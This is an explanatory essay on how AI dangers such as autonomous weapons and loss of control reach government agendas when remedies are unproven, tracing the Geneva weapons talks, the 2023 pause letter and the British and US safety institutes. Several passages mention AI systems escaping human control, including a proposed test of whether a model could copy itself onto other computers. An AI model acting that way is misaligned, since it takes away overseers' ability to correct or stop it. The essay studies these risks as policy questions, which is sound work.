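# How AI risks reach policy agendas when remedies are unproven or undeployable

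## How problems reach government agendas and when a remedy counts as ready

Governments discuss dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) such as weapons that choose their own targets, AI help with biological or computer attacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some of these dangers have appeared in real incidents, and others are still forecasts. People who warn of them usually also propose a remedy, meaning any measure to reduce a named risk, whether a technique, a rule, an institution or a ban.

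Many of these remedies are not ready. Some lack good evidence that they work, and others need equipment, technical standards or legal powers that do not exist yet. Political scientists have long studied how a danger gains official attention under those conditions and what officials then do about it. Most of their answers come from subjects unrelated to computers.

In the best-known account, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why people in and around the US federal government attend to some subjects and ignore others. According to the political scientist Gary Mucciaroni, Kingdon drew on interviews with more than 240 participants, mainly in transport and health policy.

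### Three streams and two agendas

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon divided policymaking into three separate streams, which can run in any order. He rejected the sequence in which officials spot a problem, civil servants work out the options, and politicians pick the best one. In the problem stream, people compete to persuade officials that a condition deserves their time. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often with no particular crisis in view. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest group pressure and what Kingdon called the national mood.

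Coupling happens when someone ties a recognised problem to a particular proposal during a policy window, a short period when politics gives the proposal a real chance of adoption. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Coupling usually also requires a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that has put time and reputation into getting the proposal adopted.

Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, which is the set of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention, from the decision agenda, which is the shorter list of subjects on which they are about to decide. A disaster or a new administration may be enough to put a danger on the governmental agenda, even without a proposal for dealing with it. Mallinson (2024), in a set of university lecture slides, summarizes Kingdon as saying that the streams must couple before an item moves to the decision agenda, but Kingdon himself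 wrote in terms of probability. A problem with no proposal can occasionally get a decision, but the odds rise sharply once a problem, a workable proposal and receptive politicians come together.

The reason is mostly timing. Cairney (2018) writes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that officials' attention moves quickly between subjects, while a proposal for major change takes years or decades to mature. Nobody can design a remedy from nothing before their attention moves on, so officials adopt an existing one or none.

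Cairney reads Kingdon as making a stronger claim, that officials will not dwell on a problem they believe they cannot solve, so a worked-out solution has to exist before they pay attention. If that is right, a danger without a remedy should lose its place on the governmental agenda too, and warnings about it should get only brief attention. If a remedy matters only for the final decision, the same danger could occupy officials for years, through hearings, speeches and summits, without ever coming to a vote. These predictions differ enough to check against real cases.

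Cairney separates uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, having several ways to understand the same issue. Evidence reduces uncertainty but does much less to resolve ambiguity, which people settle by persuasion, so more research on the danger does not necessarily help. His example, which Cairney and Zahariadis also use, is tobacco. Governments have seen it as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product that adults are free to use, and as an epidemic. The science on smoking mattered, but campaigners also had to talk about children and economic costs before officials settled on the view of tobacco that made strict controls look like the obvious response.

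### Which proposals survive

Long before any window opens, proposals circulate among researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts, who criticise and trim them. Kingdon called this the "policy primeval soup", and he called the slow work of making an idea acceptable "softening". Ideas tend to last, in Cairney and Zahariadis's summary of his criteria, if they have:

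- technical feasibility, meaning that the measure would work if somebody implemented it
- a fit with the values of the specialists in the field
- a tolerable cost, which often means that a slimmed-down version goes forward
- acceptance by the public, or by the part of the public that matters for the issue
- a reasonable chance that elected politicians will be receptive

Only technical feasibility concerns whether a measure reduces the harm, while the other criteria concern who will accept it. A cheap, agreeable measure with thin evidence can therefore outlast an expensive one with good evidence. It is also easy to miss that evidence for the full version of a measure may not apply to the trimmed version that officials adopt. Feasibility can also vary within a single policy. In an earlier study of privatisation in Britain, Zahariadis found that it was less of an issue for telecoms than for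 rail.

Aaron Wildavsky, a Berkeley political scientist and a founder of policy analysis, argued more starkly that a difficulty is not a problem unless somebody can do something about it and it is worth their while to try. He regarded his inability to go to Mars as only a longing to overcome his limitations, not a problem. Nor was his inability to explain how the tides influence the stock market a problem, unless he had a hypothesis about how he might affect whatever connects them.

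In the tides example, Wildavsky asked only for a hypothesis about what might help, so on his terms an unproven remedy is enough to turn a danger into a problem that governments can work on. His rule does not depend on how bad the danger is. A likely catastrophe for which nobody had any proposal would remain a difficulty. One can object that governments can always do something, even if they only pay people to look for a remedy, but then almost every difficulty would count as a problem and the rule would no longer distinguish between them.

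### Solutions that come first

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed the garbage-can model in 1972 to describe how universities and other complex organisations make decisions, and Kingdon borrowed from it. In the model, problems, solutions and people who want decisions collect in the same bin, and how they are matched depends heavily on what else happens to be there at the time. In their description, an organisation contains ready-made answers that nobody has yet matched to a question, as well as "decision makers looking for work".

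People who already favour a measure wait for a problem they can use to promote it. Cairney and Zahariadis note that people often develop solutions to deal with a different problem, to justify the work of a public body, or to help someone win an election.

This is in tension with Wildavsky's account. He began with a difficulty and asked what anyone could do about it, whereas Cohen, March and Olsen describe people who have an answer and look for a question. Both happen, and when a bill contains both a danger and a proposal, a reader cannot tell from the bill alone which came first. The order matters because a measure designed for another purpose may fit the new danger badly. The fact that a politician has attached a remedy to a danger is not evidence that the remedy works against it.

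Such matches often follow sudden events. Thomas Birkland, whose *After Disaster* (1997) covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful to a particular place or group, or that reveals the possibility of greater harm to them. Officials and the public also learn of it at the same time, so officials have no head start in deciding how to present it, and outside groups have an opening to promote their own explanation.

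Birkland found that such events had uneven effects, which depended largely on whether an organised group was ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is the classic example of an event that led to legislation. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold officials' attention on a crowded agenda unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". An event also does not improve the available remedies. It is likely to help whichever proposal is at hand, whether or not that proposal would have prevented what happened.

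### What critics find untestable

Kingdon's framework has been widely used. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 meaningful applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who use the framework. Cairney thinks its supposed strength, a flexible metaphor, is its weakness because most scholars apply it superficially and never connect its concepts to their results. In *Kingdon’s Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) found that work on the theory and work applying it to cases had developed largely separately.

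Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue in *Who Is a Stream?* that Kingdon left it unclear who acts in each of his streams. He also put everyone into one loose community of specialists, which makes it hard to see why problems and solutions would stay apart for years and then suddenly join. Saying that the streams came together describes the result without explaining how it happened.

Their own proposal assigns a different group to each stream. Networks of experts define the problem, "instrument constituencies" form around a favourite tool, and coalitions of political actors fight over what to adopt. In climate policy, for example, the people who define the problem work independently of those who favour emissions trading. If this is right, the people best placed to judge how serious a danger is may have no special knowledge of whether the proposed remedy works, and officials who trust them on the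 danger have no particular reason to trust them on the remedy.

The framework also allows circular reasoning. After Congress passes a bill, an analyst can identify an open window and a feasible proposal, and after Congress drops one, the analyst can identify whatever was missing, so neither outcome counts against the framework. Technical feasibility is the criterion most vulnerable to this problem, since an analyst may call a proposal feasible just because it survived. A fairer test uses evidence that existed before the decision and does not depend on it, such as trial results, working equipment, or an agency with the staff and legal power to do the job.

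### Unproven and undeployable remedies

Whether a measure would work if implemented is a separate question from whether anybody can implement it, and the answers often differ.

A remedy is unproven when there is no good evidence that it reduces the risk. Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983 and sent police officers into classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. Schools could start it straight away, and it spread across the United States before anyone had good evidence that it worked. Later evaluations found little or no lasting effect on drug use.

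An undeployable remedy is a measure that nobody can yet put in place, because the equipment, standard, institution, legal power or way of measuring is missing. In 1982 Congress started a federal programme to bury spent nuclear fuel deep underground and set a 1998 deadline for the government to begin taking the fuel from power companies. Specialists broadly favour deep burial as the long-term answer, but the country still has no repository for this fuel.

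D.A.R.E. needed a proper trial, but the repository needs a licensed site, so another trial would not help it. The two shortfalls can also make each other worse. Researchers struggle to test a measure that nobody can deploy, and once a government has deployed a measure, its officials have less reason to welcome a test that might embarrass them. Governments that wait for proof may also miss their chance to act. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) includes this problem in its list of the consequences of poor agenda management, noting that policy windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

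A remedy counts as ready when there is decent evidence that it reduces the named risk and the people who would run it have what they need to start. Readiness is a matter of degree and does not require a cure. In his introduction to Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (2018), B. Guy Peters writes that most policies ease a problem without ending it, and that governments are in effect running experiments, often on inadequate information. He also points out that anyone who promises only a slight improvement fares badly in politics. Advocates therefore promise to solve the problem, and often promise benefits they themselves doubt. An advocate's claim that a measure is ready deserves some skepticism, as does an opponent's claim that it is premature.

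### What governments do when a remedy is not ready

Officials who face a danger without a ready remedy have roughly six options, and they often combine them.

Governments without a ready remedy can wait, which is reasonable when better evidence is on its way and the harm is slow or reversible, but much less so when the chance to act will be gone by the time the evidence arrives. They can also fund research, which suits a remedy that is unproven or lacks a piece of equipment, but isn't much use when the missing piece is a legal power or an agreement between states.

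Legislators can require companies to report what they are doing even when nobody yet knows how to make it safe. After the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984, Congress passed a law that makes US factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, though the reporting rule itself doesn't limit those releases. Such reports may provide evidence for a stricter rule later, but legislators may also decide that reporting is enough.

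Governments can mandate a remedy before it is ready. If the technology does not exist yet, this is called technology-forcing law, and industry has to find a way to meet the requirement. Mandating an unproven remedy poses a different problem, because every company may comply fully without reducing the risk.

Governments can prohibit an activity until a remedy exists. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of their waste permanently. With a ban, officials don't have to work out how to make the activity safe, but they still have to define what is banned and catch violators. If they can do neither, the ban is itself an undeployable remedy.

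Finally, policymakers can adopt a symbolic measure, one that shows concern but that no one expects to change the risk much. The political scientist Allan McConnell describes a similar measure, the placebo policy, which governments use to show they are doing something when they are under pressure to act on a problem whose causes they cannot readily tackle. This fits the garbage-can picture as Cairney and Zahariadis describe it, in which policymakers without clear aims sometimes just want to look busy and decisive.

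A placebo policy can calm people and buy time for serious work. But it may also satisfy the demand for action, so that the danger drops off the agenda even though it is no smaller. Observers have to infer whether a measure is a placebo from whether it has a budget, who is responsible for it, what happens to those who ignore it, and whether anyone will check that the risk has fallen. Even a measure that fails on all of these can turn out to be a first step. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage it, but governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

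### Five stages

Kingdon's framework covers how subjects reach the agenda, but an unready remedy often causes its worst trouble later. Brookings counts adoption as a success when a government formally selects one idea over its competitors, and treats implementation as a separate phase with its own obstacles. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2016), in *Moving Policy Theory Forward*, argue for extending Kingdon's streams beyond agenda-setting. According to Mukherjee and Howlett, scholars who have tried this disagree about what happens after a subject reaches the formal agenda. Some keep the three streams joined, some split them again, and others add new ones.

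A plainer approach is to record how far each case got.

| Stage | What has happened | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials with the power to act are treating the danger as serious business | Hearings, summit agendas, ministers' statements |
| Formal proposal | Someone has put forward a text that a competent body could adopt | A bill, a draft regulation, a draft treaty |
| Adoption | That body has approved the text | A signed law, an agreed treaty, a company's published commitment |
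| Operation | The duties apply and the people responsible are carrying them out | Completed tests, filed reports, working equipment |
| Enforcement | Someone with authority is checking compliance and acting on breaches | Inspections, fines, court orders |

Cases do not always go through these stages in order. A company may run a safety test voluntarily for years before any legislator proposes to require it. A legislature may pass a law and then postpone the date its duties begin, leaving the measure adopted but not in operation.

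A remedy's stage of adoption is also a poor guide to its quality. Congress adopted the nuclear waste repository more than forty years ago, but it has never operated. D.A.R.E. ran in thousands of schools, although evaluations found that it did little to prevent drug use. Enforcement is weak evidence too, since a regulator can fine companies for breaking a rule that wouldn't reduce the risk even if everyone obeyed it.

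## Before 2023: autonomous weapons and long-range AI warnings

The longest-running attempt to make governments act on a danger from AI concerns autonomous weapons, which opponents call "killer robots". These weapons pick targets and attack them without anyone approving the strike. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, someone activates the weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. That person may not know what it will hit, or when or where. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI, and a remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify if its operator decides what to hit, when and where.

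Opponents of autonomous weapons fear indiscriminate attacks and deaths for which no human is accountable. They also warn that these weapons are fairly cheap to build and could spread quickly, including to armed groups and criminals.

### How the subject reached Geneva

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the following April it helped launch Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 member organisations. By November 2013 the campaigners had got the subject onto the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

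Campaigners against autonomous weapons won official attention without a focusing event such as a mass killing by robots. They proposed a simple remedy, a preemptive ban. They also had a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments agreed on before armies had brought such weapons into general use.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that experts then met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before the convention's 2016 review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the parties endorsed non-binding principles under which international law applies to these weapons and humans remain responsible for using them, but for years the talks produced little else.

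### What "meaningful human control" requires

The British group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became a central demand of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Under this principle, a person should understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge an attack, limit where and how long the weapon operates, and be able to stop it.

Most governments can accept that in general terms, but it is hard to apply. For example, an officer who takes only a few seconds to approve each target on a software-generated list may control very little. Another officer may approve no targets and still know quite well what a weapon will hit, having confined it to a small patch of empty sea for an hour.

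Some governments prefer looser wording. Since 2012 Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the US military to decide what is appropriate. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the Geneva talks, says that by early 2026 delegates there were debating "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as an alternative.

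Many supporters of a ban now want what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about which to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit any weapon whose effects its users can't adequately predict, and any that targets people directly. The German foreign ministry, in a statement quoted in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, described the prohibited class as weapons entirely beyond human control. Agreeing to that narrower ban would be a much smaller concession, since few armies want a weapon they can't control.

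### Why the remedy was hard to settle

For most of this period governments had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. A broad definition covers weapons navies have used for decades, such as the American Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, while a narrow definition may not cover any existing weapon. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a report on the 2021 review conference, added that it was unclear how far any restriction should reach because both armies and civilians use AI.

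A treaty would also be hard to check. The same drone, with the same airframe, camera and explosive, might have one setting in which an operator confirms each target and another in which the software does. An inspector who counted such drones in a warehouse couldn't tell how their owners use them, and the wreckage after an attack probably wouldn't help either. Internal records might show who or what chose the target, but the army that launched the drone holds those records. A ban on landmines is much easier to check, because inspectors can find the mines, count them and watch someone destroy them.

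In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters. The panel did not make clear whether the drones had chosen their own targets. Stern reported the same year that experts still believed humans made the final decision on the battlefield. Activists now say that armed drones have struck independently in some conflicts, but A News notes that public information often doesn't establish how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

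The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which made all of this worse because a single government can block a decision that the other 127 support.

### The case for existing law

The states that oppose a treaty argue that it is unnecessary because international humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Those duties apply to every weapon, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a crowded market breaks the law even if states haven't agreed on a definition of autonomy.

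US officials have also argued that better sensors and software could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, in which case a broad ban would cost lives. At the 2021 conference they said they preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible conduct. Britain also rejected a ban in the earlier rounds, as the government told UNA-UK, a campaign group that had written to it.

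Few people dispute that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC objects that commanders can obey it only if they can foresee and limit what a weapon will do, and some autonomous weapons make that difficult. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the assessments the law requires.

The difficulty of verification also weakens the case for relying on existing law, more than its supporters tend to admit. Prosecutors who want to hold a commander responsible for an unlawful strike need to know what the commander decided and what the software determined. If outsiders can't find that out, they will struggle to enforce both the existing rules and any new ones. Still, an army can apply its existing duties today, while a treaty would take years. The US position would be stronger if it came with a commitment to keep and release the relevant records.

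### From the 2021 failure to the 2026 review conference

Dozens of countries went to the 2021 review conference wanting a ban on autonomous weapons, but the meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate one, and the parties sent the subject back to the expert group. Some diplomats had warned that a ban would do little unless the countries that make the weapons joined, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

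In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The convention's parties responded a month later by giving the expert group until 2026 to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots accused some states of wanting a long mandate to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto (*2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023).

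The Assembly took it up anyway, and its disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a vote, approved a first resolution in November 2023 by 164 to 5. The full Assembly has since adopted resolutions by similar margins, though they can only urge governments to negotiate. The opponents have changed, while the majority has stayed about the same size. In 2023, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. On 29 October 2026, the committee approved a call for negotiations by 163 to 5, with the United States joining Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

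In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva expert group's draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recorded that the number passed 70 during one week in March 2026. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. krone.at's *Fortschritt bei Regulierung von „Killer-Robotern“* reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that nearly 130 states had agreed on a definition of the weapons after years of argument. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said the document also affirmed the need for human control, but she accused the United States and Russia, among others, of trying to weaken the text.

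Early in 2026, participants complained that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. HeadTopics reported that the September text still lacked this language and also left out software that picks targets for people to attack, such as the software the Israeli army has used in Gaza.

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with the two sides far apart. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening treaty negotiations, and campaigners wanted them finished within a year. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Russia was also contesting procedure to stop the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine.

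Delegates finished after four in the morning on 21 November. Russian objections had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a handful of words, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The delegates gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told the Associated Press that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

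Autonomous weapons received official attention within a year of the campaign's first demand. There is now a text that could become a formal proposal, but no treaty is near adoption.

### The unready remedy or the military powers

Both explanations for the stalemate have something to them, but the opposition of military powers explains more, at least since 2021.

The events of 2026 come close to testing whether the lack of a definition was the real obstacle. If it had been, the agreement in September should have made governments readier to negotiate in November. Many were, but the main opponents didn't change their positions. The United States had become more hostile since 2023, even as the text got clearer. Its counter-proposal was for a non-binding text, and a vague definition would be a problem for that too, so its objection was to being bound. It gave a similar reason in 2025 when it voted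 against a related resolution on military AI, having supported one like it the year before. Its delegation said the resolution risked leading towards a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Governments have sometimes signed weapons treaties without being able to check compliance. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nor the protocol on blinding lasers has an inspection system. Opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty are demanding verification that they did not require in those cases.

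The difficulty of checking compliance may be one reason for the opposition. An American general who expects Russia to cheat undetected has a good reason to refuse a ban, and a Russian general can reason the same way. Biological weapons and blinding lasers were also less useful to the armies that gave them up, so cheating mattered less. If so, the remedy's unreadiness contributes to the military powers' opposition and isn't a rival explanation. But if checking were their main worry, these governments would probably press for work on inspection and record-keeping. Their positions in 2021 and 2026 were mostly about whether the rules should bind them.

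The consensus rule doesn't fully explain the lack of negotiations either, because supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Campaigners went outside this same convention to get treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. About 100 countries now back binding rules on autonomous weapons, and they could start a separate process next year. They have hesitated partly because of the old warning that a treaty would do little without the countries that produce the weapons. The landmine treaty suggests that this warning is too pessimistic, since the use of mines fell sharply for many years even though the United States and Russia never joined. But campaigners could photograph a mine and show who had laid it, whereas a government outside an autonomous weapons treaty could deny using the weapons at all. The lack of a ready remedy therefore limits what a treaty would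 achieve more than it explains why negotiations haven't started.

### Warnings about advanced AI

Over the same years, a smaller group of writers warned that AI systems might become more capable than people and escape their control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014. These warnings led to very few policy proposals that a government could have adopted.

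The Future of Life Institute organised two open letters on AI in 2015. In January, the signatories of the first asked for more research into making AI reliable and beneficial. In July, the signatories of the second, many of them AI researchers, asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The institute therefore sought a ban on weapons it saw as close to deployment, and more research on dangers that were further off. This was reasonable, because nobody in 2015 knew what a safety rule for a superhuman system should contain.

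*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) collects proposals, some modest and some enormous, for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. In 2000, Bill Joy called for a complete halt to AGI research. Others wanted a treaty, university review boards, more money for safety research, or global surveillance to catch rogue projects. One author suggested that a limited AGI could do the surveillance. Most of the proposals came from academic papers and books that were not written for legislators.

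In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House science and technology committee judged that general AI was at least decades away and that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. The committee thought the best way for officials to prepare for them was to deal with the milder risks they could already see.

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined whether American officials treated AI mainly as a matter of growth and national power or had begun to take social and ethical aims seriously. He analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government had published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Using Kingdon's framework, he coded each for the problems and solutions it contained, how it framed them, and the events and statistics it cited as reasons to act.

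Schiff found a great deal of ethical language, perhaps more than in any earlier technology policy. But most of the problems and solutions were traditional, such as research funding, access to data, a skilled workforce, and the military and security implications of AI. The events and statistics that officials cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical. Among social and ethical risks, privacy, transparency and trust got significant attention, and fairness, inequality and human rights got somewhat less. Officials often raised even the more prominent concerns for another purpose, such as making AI trustworthy so that more consumers would use it. Schiff does not single out loss of control in his summary of the findings.

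Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy received concrete proposals because officials could imagine technical fixes for it. Inequality had no such fix, and addressing it required changes that many American policymakers would dislike. By that reasoning, loss of control should have done badly too, since it had no fix and no event that officials could point to. But his evidence can't separate these causes, and he says the explanation needs further work. The documents also record only what officials chose to write down, which may differ from what they worried about or funded.

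### Perry and Uuk on the neglect of policymaking

Perry and Uuk thought that researchers were partly to blame, because those who studied the risks of advanced AI had asked what governments should do but had hardly asked how governments make policy. After a proposal reaches the agenda, other people can change it, weaken it or turn it to another use before an agency carries it out. Perry and Uuk wanted a new field of research to study this process, and they thought the field's findings should shape proposals from the start.

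Using the surveillance AI as their example, they asked whether, even if a legislature passed a law to create one, the law would still do what its designers intended after legislators and officials had finished with it, or whether the system's mission would gradually expand. They also argued that the politics would depend on the measure. A basic income would start a national fight because it moves money between classes, while safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and business. They therefore suggested that advocates consider which measures to try first, perhaps starting with something cheap, such as an advisory body.

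Perry and Uuk's complaint about neglect was fair when they made it. A few years later, Schiff still found that scholars had rarely applied the leading theories of agenda-setting to technology and knew little about how AI policy reached the agenda. The weapons talks also support their warning about distortion, since the experts' text lost its wording on predictability and reliability during negotiations to reach consensus. Perry and Uuk were less convincing about who takes part, because safety rules for weapons are also regulation and have drawn in two popes and hundreds of campaign groups.

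Perry and Uuk say little about whether the remedies would work, which is a more serious weakness. In 2019 nobody could build an AI to monitor the world for dangerous AI projects, so passing a law to create one was a secondary problem. The same was true of safety standards, because researchers had no accepted way to measure whether an advanced system was safe. An advocate who followed their advice might have found a sponsor and a willing committee, but would have had no tested standard to offer them.

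## 2023: extinction risk reaches heads of government

Warnings about advanced AI reached heads of government soon after the public could try the technology. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Less than a year later, the British prime minister hosted more than two dozen governments to discuss whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

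ChatGPT's release showed officials and the public at the same time what such systems could do, and it gave groups that had worked on the subject for years an opening to explain what it meant. It wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, though, since it didn't harm a particular place or group.

### A pause, a licence and one sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the two open letters of 2015, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, warned of propaganda, lost jobs, and machines that might eventually replace people or escape their control. They proposed that companies use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and that governments impose a moratorium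 if the companies refused to pause.

Governments could not have deployed a pause in 2023, because officials had no way to tell who was training which AI systems and nobody knew what the new safety rules should contain. None of the leading laboratories stopped voluntarily. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors responded to the letter proposing a pause by calling for attention to concrete, short-term risks instead.

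On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a different remedy to a US Senate subcommittee. A federal agency would license the development of models above some level of capability, and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Those standards might include a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. The senators spent much of the hearing on more immediate dangers, such as election disinformation, copyright infringement and job losses.

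Licensing requires rules on which models need a licence and what a company must do to get one, and nobody had settled either point. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, still included licensing in an outline for legislation that September, but Congress never adopted it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

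Two weeks after the first hearing, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals. The centre deliberately left out remedies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs it, told the *New York Times* that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message.

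In Wildavsky's terms, the signatories had described a difficulty and not a problem, yet political leaders took it up quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read their statement out in her annual address that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, repeated it in October. The public was less interested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out, but from a very low base.

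### Why Britain chose a testing body

In March 2023 Sunak's government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply general principles without a new law. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely.

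Sunak's remedy was an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would examine the most capable models. He gave two reasons. Only the companies that built these models were testing them for safety, and he didn't think the public should rely on them "marking their own homework". He also asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models but didn't mention extinction. A smaller group of governments, without China, reached a non-binding agreement with the leading companies that states should help to test new models before and after release.

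Sunak's reasoning was sound, though limited. A law requiring companies to prove that a model is safe would have needed a definition of safety and a test for it, and researchers had neither. A testing body could start work without them and perhaps help to produce them. Ministers could also set one up within months, without an Act of Parliament, by converting the £100 million taskforce on advanced AI they had created that spring.

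But his argument applied only to laws that depend on knowing what makes a model safe. Parliament could still have required companies to give testers access to their models or to report serious incidents. Congress had done something similar for chemical factories after Bhopal. Britain instead relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, probably as much because the government wanted to attract AI investment as because of gaps in the science.

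Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, puts more weight on how people described the danger. Using policy analysis focused on the role of ideas, she found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She regards the power to set the digital policy agenda as a distinct form of power that could worsen or reduce the technology's effects.

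The timing fits her account. But a study of one government in one crisis can't easily separate the effect of the framing from the effect of other motives, such as Sunak's wish to give Britain a leading role in technology after Brexit. The change was also partial, because ministers kept their March plan for most uses of AI and still proposed no new law.

### Three years of voluntary testing

On the first day of the summit, US vice-president Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would create an AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release.

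The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to keep working with companies through voluntary agreements. The administration's main response to the incidents of 2026 was also a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. Under it, internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Trump was still encouraging the industry to police itself.

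Britain came closer to a law. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in its first legislative programme. Ministers then delayed the bill more than once in 2025, reportedly in part because they didn't want to diverge from the Trump administration. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own bill to create an AI regulator, but it ran out of time before the election and he had to reintroduce it.

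Meanwhile, in February 2025, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that it would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications. That month Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, credits Britain with a leading role in that field before its policy changed sharply.

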